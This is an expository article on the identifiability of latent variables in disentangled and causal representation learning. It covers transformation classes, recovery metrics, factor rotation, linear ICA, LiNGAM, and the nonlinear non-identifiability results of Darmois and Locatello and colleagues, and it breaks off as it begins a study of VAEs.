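# Identifiability of latent variables in disentangled and causal representation learning

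## What it means for a latent variable to be identifiable

A statistical model is identifiable when unlimited data would leave only one possible value for each of its unknown quantities. In machine learning, those quantities are often latent variables, which nobody observes and which a model uses to explain the observations. If the observation is a photograph, for example, the kind of object in it, the object's position and colour, and the lighting are latent variables that together produced the image.

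Disentangled and causal representation learning both aim to recover latent variables from raw data. The goal of disentanglement is a representation in which each coordinate reflects one true factor of variation. Causal representation learning allows the factors to cause one another, and its goal is to find factors that respond predictably to interventions. Both are difficult because many different sets of latent variables can explain the same data equally well. Identifiability theory is the study of which assumptions leave only one set.

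The theory matters beyond those fields because it could help explain why different learners might form the same abstractions. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on effectively the same representation despite different objectives, kinds of data and engineering choices. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that the proposal lacked a conclusive mathematical account of when and why convergence should happen, and identifiability theorems are the obvious candidates for one.

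### The definition, and a coin that hides its parameters

The latent variables z are a list of d numbers, and a mixing function f maps them to an observation x = f(z). A model consists of a set of candidate mixing functions and a set of candidate distributions for z. A parameter θ specifies one choice from each set, and together these determine a distribution P_θ over observations. The learner has only samples of x, and trains an encoder g, meant to undo f, that maps each observation to a representation ẑ = g(x).

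Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition, under which a model is identifiable if θ₁ = θ₂ whenever P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x. Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

A model of a coin toss whose only parameter is the probability of heads is identifiable, because the long-run share of heads equals that probability. A computer simulation could instead draw a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and print "heads" if z is at least zero. The probability of heads is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The simulation prints heads about 69% of the time with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and also with μ = 5 and σ = 10.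 Running the simulation more times improves the estimate of μ/σ but can't determine μ and σ separately.

Multiplying μ, σ and every draw z by the same positive constant leaves every toss unchanged. If μ is not zero, no other change to μ and σ does this, so the pair is still identifiable up to a common scale. Nearly every positive result about latent variables likewise shows that they are identifiable up to some set of transformations.

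In the coin example, even someone who knew μ and σ could not recover the value of z from "heads", because thresholding destroys information. Most theorems avoid this problem by assuming that f is injective, meaning that different latent values always give different observations. Noise causes a similar problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that with a noisy mixture, knowing the mixing function exactly still gives only a probability distribution over the latent values behind an observation.

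### Identifiability up to a class of transformations

Suppose two models, a and b, produce exactly the same distribution of observations. Applying f_a to a latent value in model a gives an observation, and applying the inverse of f_b to that observation gives the latent value that model b assigns to it. The composite map A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a therefore translates model a's latent variables into model b's.

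Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) prove in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that such translations account for all of a model's ambiguity, provided the mixing functions are injective and share the same range. A translation must arise from two mixing functions that the model allows, and it must carry one allowed latent distribution into another. The model's ambiguity is the set of translations that meet both conditions, and allowing fewer mixing functions or fewer latent distributions can shrink this set. With linear mixing and Gaussian latent variables, for instance, the set still contains rotations. With flexible neural networks and no further restriction, it contains smooth invertible functions of the latent space in general, according to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025).

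A model is identifiable up to a class H of transformations if any two versions of it that satisfy its assumptions and produce the same data distribution have latent variables related by a transformation in H. If f generates observations from the true latent variables and g is the encoder, this means that g ∘ f = h for some h in H, so encoding an observation returns the true latent variables transformed by h.

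*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses images of a white square on a black background. The images have two factors, the horizontal position p of the square's centre and its size r, which is half the side length. Suppose one learner outputs exactly (p, r). For each class, the table gives an output that a second learner could have.

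| Class | Form of h | Possible output of the second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Reorder the coordinates, multiply each by a nonzero constant | (2r, −10p) |
| Componentwise functions | Reorder, then apply an invertible function to each coordinate separately | (4r², p), with area in place of half-width |
| Rotations | Multiply by an orthogonal matrix | ((p − r)/√2, (p + r)/√2), the left and right edges, rescaled |
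| Linear maps | Multiply by any invertible matrix | (p − r, r), left edge and half-width |
| Functions within a block | Apply an invertible function to each group of coordinates | If the square also moves vertically: distance and angle of its centre from a corner of the frame, then r |
| Any invertible function | No restriction beyond smoothness and an inverse | (u, p + u²), where u = r + p² |

The learners in the first row differ only in their conventions. Nelson and colleagues note that the data cannot determine whether a position should run from left to right or from right to left. Some definitions also fix the scale. *DSReg* (2026), for example, requires recovery up to order and sign only.

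When latent variables are identified up to componentwise functions, different learners recover the same features but on different scales. This is harmless for many purposes, but Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that one cannot estimate the average effect of a treatment if the treatment or the outcome is known only up to a nonlinear transformation. An analyst can still adjust for a confounder, a common cause of both, if it is known up to an invertible transformation.

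Rotation changes what each coordinate represents. One learner's coordinates are position and size, the other's are two edges, and no coordinate of the first matches any coordinate of the second. The distance between any two images in latent space is still the same for both learners. A general linear map does not preserve these distances, but it does preserve anything computed by a linear readout, because the second learner can absorb the matrix into its readout weights. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) justifies the linear class on the grounds that the representations are similar enough to be interchangeable in later tasks.

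Block identifiability separates position from size but does not determine the coordinates used for position. In the last row, the two learners have in common only that neither has discarded information. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) notes that identifiability up to a class is relevant only if the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

The rows run roughly from strong to weak, but a result in one row does not always imply those below it. For example, recovery up to a linear map and recovery up to componentwise functions do not imply each other, because replacing half-width by area is not a linear map and rotating the coordinates is not a componentwise function. Some theorems combine classes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves recovery up to componentwise functions with a linear map between them, and under further conditions the linear map often reduces to a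 reordering.

How much identifiability is enough depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if its result is the same for all models that fit equally well. For example, if those models differ only by rotations of the latent space, measuring the distance between two points is identifiable, but finding the coordinate that represents size is not.

### Agreement between learners and agreement with the truth

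So far the second learner could be another trained network or nature itself. Nelson and colleagues define these two cases separately. Let g and g′ be encoders from any two training runs that reached the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to H if g = h ∘ g′ for some h in H. It is structurally identifiable up to H if h ∘ g = u for some h in H, where u(x) stands for the true latent variables behind x. Reizinger and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "relative" and "absolute" identifiability. Their relative version also covers two different networks with different training losses, which is closer to the convergence hypothesis than two runs of one network.

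Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h ∘ g = u and h′ ∘ g′ = u, then h ∘ g = h′ ∘ g′, and applying h⁻¹ to both sides gives g = h⁻¹ ∘ h′ ∘ g′. This requires H to be closed under inverses and composition, as all the classes in the table are. Nelson and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If every run comes within δ of the truth after a transformation, then any two runs come within 2Cδ of each other after a transformation, where C bounds how much the transformations can stretch a vector. C is 1 for rotations but may be very large for linear maps, in which case the guarantee is weak.

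The converse fails because learners can agree on a wrong answer, as in ordinary regression. If y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every learner fits a straight line by least squares, then with enough data they all find y = x − 1/6. They have identified the straight line nearest to the true curve, but not the curve itself. They agree partly because they are all restricted to straight lines.

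Structural claims require someone to specify the true factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that claiming to recover them requires the philosophical position that the latent variables are objectively real and that the model contains the true distribution. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives an example in which the true factors are hard to choose even though the physics is fully known. A current runs through a resistor, and sensors record temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A learner could correctly output all four quantities or only temperature and current, depending on the level of description. Similarly, a learner that outputs the edges of the square has failed only if position and size are taken to be the true factors.

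### Idealisations that most theorems share

Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, which no real learner has, so that the distribution of observations is known exactly. For this reason, Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe identifiability as an asymptotic property. Reizinger and colleagues could point to only a few finite-sample analyses.

The theorems also assume that the learner has reached a global optimum of its loss. Real training stops near one, and Reizinger and colleagues cite work in which small differences in loss close to the optimum went with qualitatively different models. This seems the most serious gap for claims about large networks, since a model that nearly minimises the loss may not have a representation close to that of an exact minimiser. Nelson and colleagues take a first step towards closing this gap with definitions that allow an error tolerance.

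Finally, theorists usually assume that the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true mixing function and the true latent distribution are among the candidates. Structural results generally depend on this assumption, while statistical results can hold without it, as with the straight lines fitted to a curve. Researchers have begun to relax it for structural claims too. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) obtains approximate recovery of a subspace but leaves approximate recovery of single variables to future work.

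### Measuring recovery

In a synthetic experiment the researcher knows z and can compare it with ẑ. The commonest score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation between every true variable and every learned variable, picks the one-to-one matching π with the largest total, and averages:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a score of 1 means the model recovers the latent variables up to order and scale. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, the score is also 1 when the model recovers a monotone function of a variable, such as area instead of half-width.

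The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of the variance in a true variable that a regression on ẑ explains. On held-out data, it is negative when the regression predicts worse than the average would. When the regression is linear, R² tests linear identifiability. For groups of variables, *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, treats R² = 1 as perfect block recovery.

Canonical correlation analysis compares two representations symmetrically. It finds the pair of linear combinations, one of each representation's coordinates, that correlate most strongly, then repeatedly finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Invertible linear maps leave these correlations unchanged, and an average of 1 over all pairs means that two representations of equal dimension agree up to a linear map.

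The square example shows how far the scores can diverge. If position and size are independent with equal variance, and the learner outputs the two edges, then each edge has a correlation of magnitude 1/√2 with both position and size. MCC is therefore about 0.71, while R² and every canonical correlation equal 1. All these values are correct, because rotating the latents can change MCC but not R² or the canonical correlations.

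Other discrepancies are real errors. Joshi and colleagues constructed encoders by hand, so that they knew the right answer, and checked what the metrics returned:

- When the true factors are strongly correlated, MCC can approach 1 for an encoder that mixes them all, because a typical mixture then correlates with every factor. The false scores reached 0.97.
- MCC stayed at 1.0 for an encoder that kept a single factor and dropped the rest, since the matching counts only matched pairs.
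- An encoder that output pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned coordinates as samples. The best of many chance correlations is large in a small sample. R² did not have this problem.

They advise against trusting MCC once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A language model with 4,096 coordinates, tested on a few hundred samples, far exceeds that limit.

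R² has a different weakness when the latent variables cause one another. It measures predictability, so it can be high even for variables the encoder was meant to exclude. Yao and colleagues trained an encoder to capture only one of three causally related variables. It predicted that variable with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because the first variable carries information about them. Instead of relying on R², the researchers test whether a learned variable still depends on each latent variable once the others are known, and count the results that contradict the theory. The count averaged 0.12 for this encoder and 2.0 for a version with the other two variables deliberately mixed in.

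An average score can also hide uneven recovery across latent variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a study of a self-supervised training method, reports R² separately for each latent variable in one of its tests. On one set of simulated trajectories, the encoder's R² was 0.71 for the first variable and −0.03 for the second.

For most real data nobody knows z, so trained models can only be compared with each other. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) does this for two molecular datasets, training each model five times from different random seeds and computing MCC between every pair of runs. The scores dropped quickly from above 0.9 to much lower values as the number of latent dimensions increased. A high score is evidence only of statistical identifiability, because models can agree with each other and still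 be wrong, as five straight lines fitted to the same curve would.

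## Linear mixtures: why Gaussian factors can be rotated and non-Gaussian ones cannot

The simplest mixing functions are linear, and psychologists were fitting them to test scores decades before anyone trained a deep network. In classical factor analysis, a person's scores on m tests form a vector x, and the model explains them by n latent variables z, called factors:

x = Az + ε

The entries of the m × n matrix A, called loadings, measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The noise ε is uncorrelated across tests. The factors are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with unit variance.

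The data cannot determine A, and the density of x shows why. Suppose there is no noise, there are as many tests as factors, and A is an orthogonal matrix U. The density of x is then the density of z evaluated at Uᵀx:

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²)

The second equality holds because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths. U has dropped out, so every orthogonal matrix gives the same distribution of data.

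The same thing happens for any A, with or without noise. If R is a rotation, then ARᵀ and Rz have the same product as A and z, and the rotated factors Rz are still Gaussian and uncorrelated with unit variance. When A is square, it has n² unknown entries, but the covariance matrix of the n tests has only n(n+1)/2 distinct entries. The difference, n(n−1)/2, is the number of angles that specify a rotation, so one angle is free with two factors and 45 are free with ten. More data can't help, because a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance.

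### The dispute over rotated factors in psychology

The free angle mattered to psychologists because they wanted to interpret the factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam whose results two factors summarise well. After a suitable rotation, an analyst might recognise one factor as linguistic intelligence and the other as logical-mathematical intelligence. Rotating the factors another 45 degrees would give something like overall ability and the difference between the two skills, and would fit the results equally well.

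Much of the argument about general intelligence was over this choice of axes. Charles Spearman placed an axis through the middle of the test scores and called it g, the general factor. Louis Thurstone rotated the axes towards clusters of related tests, and g disappeared. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded in 1981 that g could not be a real property of minds if it appeared under only some of many equivalent placements of the axes. In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, a retrospective review of Gould's book, Carroll (1995) conceded that rotation loses no information but denied that every placement is equally good. Thurstone had looked for "simple structure", a rotation in which most loadings are zero, and Carroll argued that this criterion adds information about what each test measures. Carroll also pointed out that Thurstone later allowed the factors to correlate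 and accepted a general factor behind the correlations. He estimated that such a factor typically accounts for about half of the variance that a cognitive test shares with other tests.

Gould was right about the Gaussian model, and Carroll's reply depends on an added assumption. The data can show whether a rotation with many near-zero loadings exists, but that rotation fits no better than any other. Preferring it therefore means assuming that each real ability affects only a few tests.

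In practice, analysts came to choose the rotation by convention. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, recalls that rotation by hand took weeks or months and left plenty of room for the analyst's own views. Computers replaced this with fixed criteria, above all varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958 and which still dominated leading psychology journals four decades later. A fixed criterion gives everyone the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. Thurstone had built a test case from 30 imaginary boxes with 26 measurements, all functions of height, length and weight. He recovered the three dimensions by hand, knowing what to look for. According to Browne, varimax fails on these data because most of the measurements depend on more than one dimension.

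### Two sources that are not Gaussian

The freedom to rotate depends on the factors being Gaussian. By a theorem that Rohe and Zeng trace to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore keeps the linear model but assumes that the latent variables, which it calls sources, are independent and non-Gaussian. The standard version has no noise and as many observed variables as sources, so that A is invertible. (Dictionary learning, a relative of ICA, allows noise and more sources than observations.)

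Take again the white square with centre position p and half-width r, and suppose that an instrument reports only the positions of its left and right edges, p − r and p + r. The observations are then a linear mixture of position and size. Let p and r be independent and uniformly distributed with equal variance. After centring and rescaling to unit variance they become z₁ and z₂, which each range from −√3 to √3, and the rescaled edges are

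y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

This is a 45-degree rotation. The edges, like position and size, are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so covariances cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

Fourth moments can distinguish the uniform sources from rotated mixtures of them. The excess kurtosis of a centred variable, E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3, is zero for a Gaussian. For the uniform sources, E[z⁴] = 9/5, which gives −1.2. For either edge, E[y⁴] = (9/5 + 6 + 9/5)/4 = 2.4, which gives −0.6. At a general angle θ the excess kurtosis is −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is furthest from zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. A learner could therefore recover position and size by trying every angle and keeping the one with the most extreme kurtosis. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this pattern with the central limit theorem. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian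 than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations are the unmixed ones.

The edges are also dependent, although they are uncorrelated. The right edge reaches its furthest point, y₂ = √6, only if position and size are both at their maximum, and the left edge is then at its average. Over all squares, E[y₁²y₂²] is 0.4, but it would be 1 if the edges were independent.

Making the outputs independent and making them non-Gaussian are closely related aims. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, derives an identity that holds for every invertible linear transformation y of the data:

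I(y) = C(y) − Σᵢ G(yᵢ) + constant

I is the mutual information between the outputs, which is zero only if they are independent. C measures how correlated they are, and G(yᵢ) measures how far output i is from a Gaussian with the same variance. Once the outputs are uncorrelated, C is zero, and any rotation that increases the sum of the G(yᵢ) reduces I by the same amount. If the data are Gaussian, every G(yᵢ) is zero at every angle, so maximising the sum cannot identify the rotation.

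If the square's two edges, rather than its position and size, had been independent and uniform, the same procedure would have returned the edges. ICA assumes that whichever variables are independent are the true factors. For non-Gaussian data this assumption can at least be tested, because, as Cardoso notes, in general no linear transformation makes the outputs independent. One exists only if the data are a linear mixture of independent sources.

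### Why independence fixes the axes

Kurtosis worked for uniform sources, but the general result needs a proof that covers other distributions, and Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short one. Suppose some linear transformation of x has independent outputs ẑ. Since x is linear in z, ẑ is too, so ẑ = Qz for some invertible matrix Q. The aim is to show that Q can only reorder and rescale the sources.

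Scale every source and every output to unit variance. Both vectors then have the identity as their covariance matrix, so QQᵀ = I and Q is orthogonal. It follows that z = Qᵀẑ, and the log density of the outputs is the sum of the log densities of the sources:

log p(ẑ) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(zᵢ), where zᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼᵢ ẑⱼ

Because the outputs are independent, the left side must also be a sum of functions that each involve only one ẑₖ. Differentiating such a sum with respect to two different outputs gives zero. Doing the same to the right side gives, for every k ≠ l,

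Σᵢ qₖᵢ qₗᵢ dᵢ = 0, where dᵢ = (log pᵢ)″(zᵢ)

With two sources and a rotation by θ, this reduces to cos θ sin θ (d₁ − d₂) = 0, so either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees or d₁ = d₂ at every point. Since d₁ depends only on z₁, d₂ depends only on z₂, and the two sources vary independently, d₁ and d₂ can be equal everywhere only if both are the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian.

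For more sources, the equations combine into QDQᵀ = C, where D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ and C is another diagonal matrix. If all the sources are Gaussian with unit variance, D is −I everywhere, and every orthogonal Q satisfies the equation. If a source is not Gaussian, its dᵢ varies continuously and so takes every value in some interval. As long as at most one source is Gaussian, we can therefore choose a point z where all the dᵢ differ. At that point, QDQᵀ is an eigendecomposition of C with distinct eigenvalues, and the columns of Q are the eigenvectors. Because C is diagonal with distinct entries, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. Each column of Q therefore has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so Q can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

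This version of the argument assumes smooth densities, so, strictly speaking, it doesn't cover the uniform sources, whose density drops abruptly to zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the argument also works with characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of the densities, in which case it assumes little more than finite variances.

The result is much older than this proof. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace it to a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian or constant. Pierre Comon applied this to separating mixed signals in the early 1990s and set out the method in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994).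 Comon's theorem requires at most one Gaussian source and no constant ones. It also shows that pairwise independence of the outputs is enough, which is easier to check than independence of all of them together.

When two or more sources are Gaussian, each non-Gaussian source can still be recovered individually, and the Gaussian sources can rotate only among themselves. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one output, and since Q is orthogonal, no other source can contribute to that output.

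The order, sign and scale of the sources remain unknown. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, and the proof sets the variances to 1 only by convention. Factor analysis has no ambiguity of scale. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that it fixes the latent distribution in advance, which rescaling would change but rotation would not. ICA leaves the source distributions open, so the sources can be rescaled but not rotated.

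### Varimax as a form of ICA

The theorem partly justifies the psychologists' convention. With variances fixed, varimax chooses the rotation with the largest average fourth power, and so maximises kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers independent factors up to order and sign if each has a kurtosis above 3, the Gaussian value. They also show that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, meets this condition. When Thurstone looked for many zeros, he was therefore informally checking that the rotation was identifiable. Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Before rotation, the plotted points lay along streaks from the origin, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

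The defence does not extend to the uniform sources above, where varimax would choose the 45-degree mixture because its excess kurtosis of −0.6 is the largest available. Heavy-tailed factors that are close to Gaussian also require a lot of data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size whose leading term grows as 1/(κ − 3)² as the kurtosis κ approaches 3, so halving κ − 3 quadruples that term. The theorem also assumes independent factors, while Browne reports a general feeling among factor analysts that correlated ones are more plausible, so it does not decide whether g exists.

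### Using time instead of non-Gaussianity

The proof worked because non-Gaussianity gave D distinct diagonal entries. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two other ways to get distinct entries for time series, and both work even if every source is Gaussian.

One uses autocorrelation, the correlation of a source with its own past. Rescaling the observations to be uncorrelated with unit variance makes them a rotation x = Qz of the sources. The covariance between x now and x at τ steps earlier is then QDQᵀ, where D contains each source's autocorrelation at lag τ. If these autocorrelations all differ, the eigendecomposition again determines Q up to order and sign. Suppose the white square now moves and changes size over time, with a one-step autocorrelation of 0.9 for position and 0.1 for size. The left edge now and the right edge one step earlier then have covariance (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. The corresponding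 covariance for position and size is zero, so a learner can reject the edges as sources. If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero for the edges too. In general, the method requires any two sources to differ in autocorrelation at some lag.

The other route uses variances that change over time. Suppose we rescale the data so that all sources have unit variance in one stretch of the recording. In a later stretch, the covariance matrix is QDQᵀ, with the new variances in D. If the variance of size has risen to 4 while that of position is still 1, the edges have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If both variances had risen to 4, the edges would have stayed uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that changing variances are common in recordings of brain activity, natural video and financial data. Both kinds of time structure also help with nonlinear mixtures, where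 non-Gaussianity is not enough.

### Telling cause from effect

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem can also determine the direction of causation between observed variables. Suppose that x₁ causes x₂ through x₂ = bx₁ + e, where b is not zero and the disturbance e is independent of x₁. Fitting the reverse model x₁ = cx₂ + e′ by least squares makes e′ uncorrelated with x₂. If x₁ and e are Gaussian, e′ is also independent of x₂, and the two directions fit equally well. But x₂ = bx₁ + e and e′ = (1 − bc)x₁ − ce are weighted sums of the same two independent variables, so they can be independent only if x₁ and e are both Gaussian. Otherwise, the residual e′ depends on x₂, the supposed cause. With more variables, the causal model x = Bx + e becomes x = (I − B)⁻¹e, which is an ICA model with the disturbances as sources. ICA does not reveal which disturbance belongs to which variable, but Hyvärinen and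 colleagues show that they can be matched if there are no causal loops. With two variables, I − B has ones on its diagonal and a single zero off it, and listing the disturbances in the wrong order would put the zero on the diagonal. Shimizu and colleagues introduced this model in 2006 as LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. It assumes independent disturbances, so a hidden common cause of two variables can invalidate its conclusions.

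## Nonlinear mixtures: why independence alone does not pick out the factors

Linear ICA works because rotating independent non-Gaussian sources makes them dependent. But the pixel values of an image are a highly nonlinear function of an object's position and size. The obvious extension of ICA keeps the sources independent but allows the mixing function to be any smooth invertible function. Independence then no longer determines the sources, even if they are non-Gaussian.

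### Darmois's construction

The argument dates from 1952 and is due to Darmois, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. Take two observed variables x₁ and x₂ with any joint density, and define

u = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The variable u is the percentile rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. Percentile ranks are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, so u has the same distribution whatever the value of x₁ and is therefore independent of it. Together, x₁ and u determine x₂, so the pair (x₁, u) explains the data perfectly with independent latent variables, even if x₁ was not one of the original sources.

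Consider again the white square with independent, uniform position and size, and an instrument that reports only its left and right edges. Centre the edges and rescale them so that each ranges from −1 to 1, and write a for the left edge and b for the right. Since the edges are a 45-degree rotation of two uniform variables, the pairs (a, b) fill the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1 evenly. For a given a, then, b is uniform between −(1 − |a|) and 1 − |a|. Linear ICA could reject the edges because this range shrinks as a moves away from zero. But the ratio

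v = b / (1 − |a|)

is uniform between −1 and 1 for every a. (Darmois's u is the same variable on a different scale, (1 + v)/2.) The left edge and this ratio are exactly independent, so a nonlinear version of ICA has no grounds for preferring position and size.

The starting point is also arbitrary. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can start with any function of x₁ and x₂ and then build a second variable that is independent of it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result "the absurd case" in which any observed variable could count as an independent component. Knowing the distributions of the true sources would not help, because each new variable can be transformed separately to have any continuous distribution without affecting independence.

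Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables in 1999. Their method adds one variable at a time, much as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation builds a set of perpendicular vectors. If m variables are already independent and uniform, the percentile rank of another observed variable, conditional on those m, is also uniform and independent of them. Repeating this step turns n observed variables into n independent ones. Mixing the observed variables linearly beforehand generally gives a different and unrelated set of independent variables.

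When the mixture can be any nonlinear function, independent latent variables always exist, and there are infinitely many sets of them. Every dataset is therefore consistent with independent sources, whereas an analyst can test that assumption if the mixture is linear. The proof for linear mixtures fails here because it relies on a single matrix Q satisfying the same equation at every point, but a nonlinear function's matrix of derivatives varies from point to point.

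### Rotating the factors through a Gaussian

Darmois's method leaves one of the chosen variables unchanged. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, constructed alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one. Their theorem, where T is the function that turns old factors into new ones, is as follows.

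Let d > 1, and let z have any distribution with a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many bijections T from the support of z (the set of values it can take) to itself such that

- ∂Tᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u;
- P(T(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in the support.

The first condition means that changing any one of the old factors changes all the new ones. The second means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so the new factors are independent too.

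The proof builds T in four steps:

1. Replace each factor zᵢ by its percentile rank Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to each one. The results are independent standard normals.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix Q with no zero entries. The results are still independent standard normals, because of the same freedom that troubled factor analysis.
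4. Undo the first two steps by applying Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate. This restores the original distribution.

Each step is invertible, so T is too. Only the third step mixes coordinates, so by the chain rule ∂Tᵢ/∂uⱼ is the entry Qᵢⱼ multiplied by derivatives of one-dimensional increasing functions. These factors are all nonzero almost everywhere. Infinitely many matrices are suitable. In two dimensions, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. In higher dimensions, Locatello and colleagues use I − 2vvᵀ for a suitable unit vector v. For example, v = (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives a matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else.

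Suppose the first factor is the position of the white square and the second is its size, both rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The table shows how a 45-degree rotation changes the values for two images.

| Step | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| True position and size | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.7) |
| After Φ⁻¹ | (1.28, 0) | (1.28, 0.52) |
| After rotation | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.54, 1.28) |
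| After Φ: alternative factors | (0.82, 0.82) | (0.70, 0.90) |

The squares differ only in size, but they differ in both alternative factors. Over the whole dataset, the alternative factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, just like position and size. If f is the true mixing function, a second model can use the alternative factors as its latent variables and f ∘ T⁻¹ as its mixing function. It converts (0.82, 0.82) back to (0.9, 0.5) and draws the same square, so it produces every image exactly as often as the first model does. Rotating the uniform factors directly would have produced the diamond, whose coordinates are dependent. Converting the factors to Gaussian variables before rotating them keeps them independent, and converting them back to uniform variables gives them the same kurtosis as before.

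Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's result. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the older work but say their explicit construction of completely entangled factors is new.

### What the theorem covers

Suppose a method, given only images, returns a representation perfectly aligned with z. The same representation is entangled relative to T(z). Either set of factors could have generated the images. The method would receive the same data and return the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. More data would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reaches the right answer with unlimited examples.

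The argument depends on three conditions. First, the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. Second, the mixing function is arbitrary, so f ∘ T⁻¹ is allowed whenever f is. If the model allows only linear functions, f ∘ T⁻¹ is usually excluded, and Comon's theorem applies instead. Third, the learner has only separate observations, with no labels and no information about which images belong together. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois's counterexample also depends on this condition, because it assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. In a video, the left edge and the ratio v could be independent within each frame but still depend on each other across frames.

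A particular network may still succeed on a particular set of images, because any real training procedure favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, and the favoured ones may be correct. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must favour a specific set of solutions, and those solutions must match the true factors of the data. In a later commentary, they state more openly that the theorem ignores any structure in real generative processes, and that suitable biases may be enough in practice.

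The result also concerns only how the information is divided into variables. Because T is invertible, the pair (0.82, 0.82) determines the square completely, so a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough labels could predict anything from this pair that it could predict from position and size. But recovering the position now takes both coordinates and a nonlinear formula, so a linear classifier may do worse. Enlarging the square without moving it requires changing both coordinates together, along a curve. Two learners could have the same information about every image without sharing any variables, which matters for claims about shared concepts.

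### A study of 12,000 models

Experiments were needed to test whether existing methods had the right biases. Around 2019, the best disentanglement scores came from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution in latent space, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A decoder, which serves as the mixing function, reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal. This penalty discourages variances that are too small, which would make the encoding too precise.

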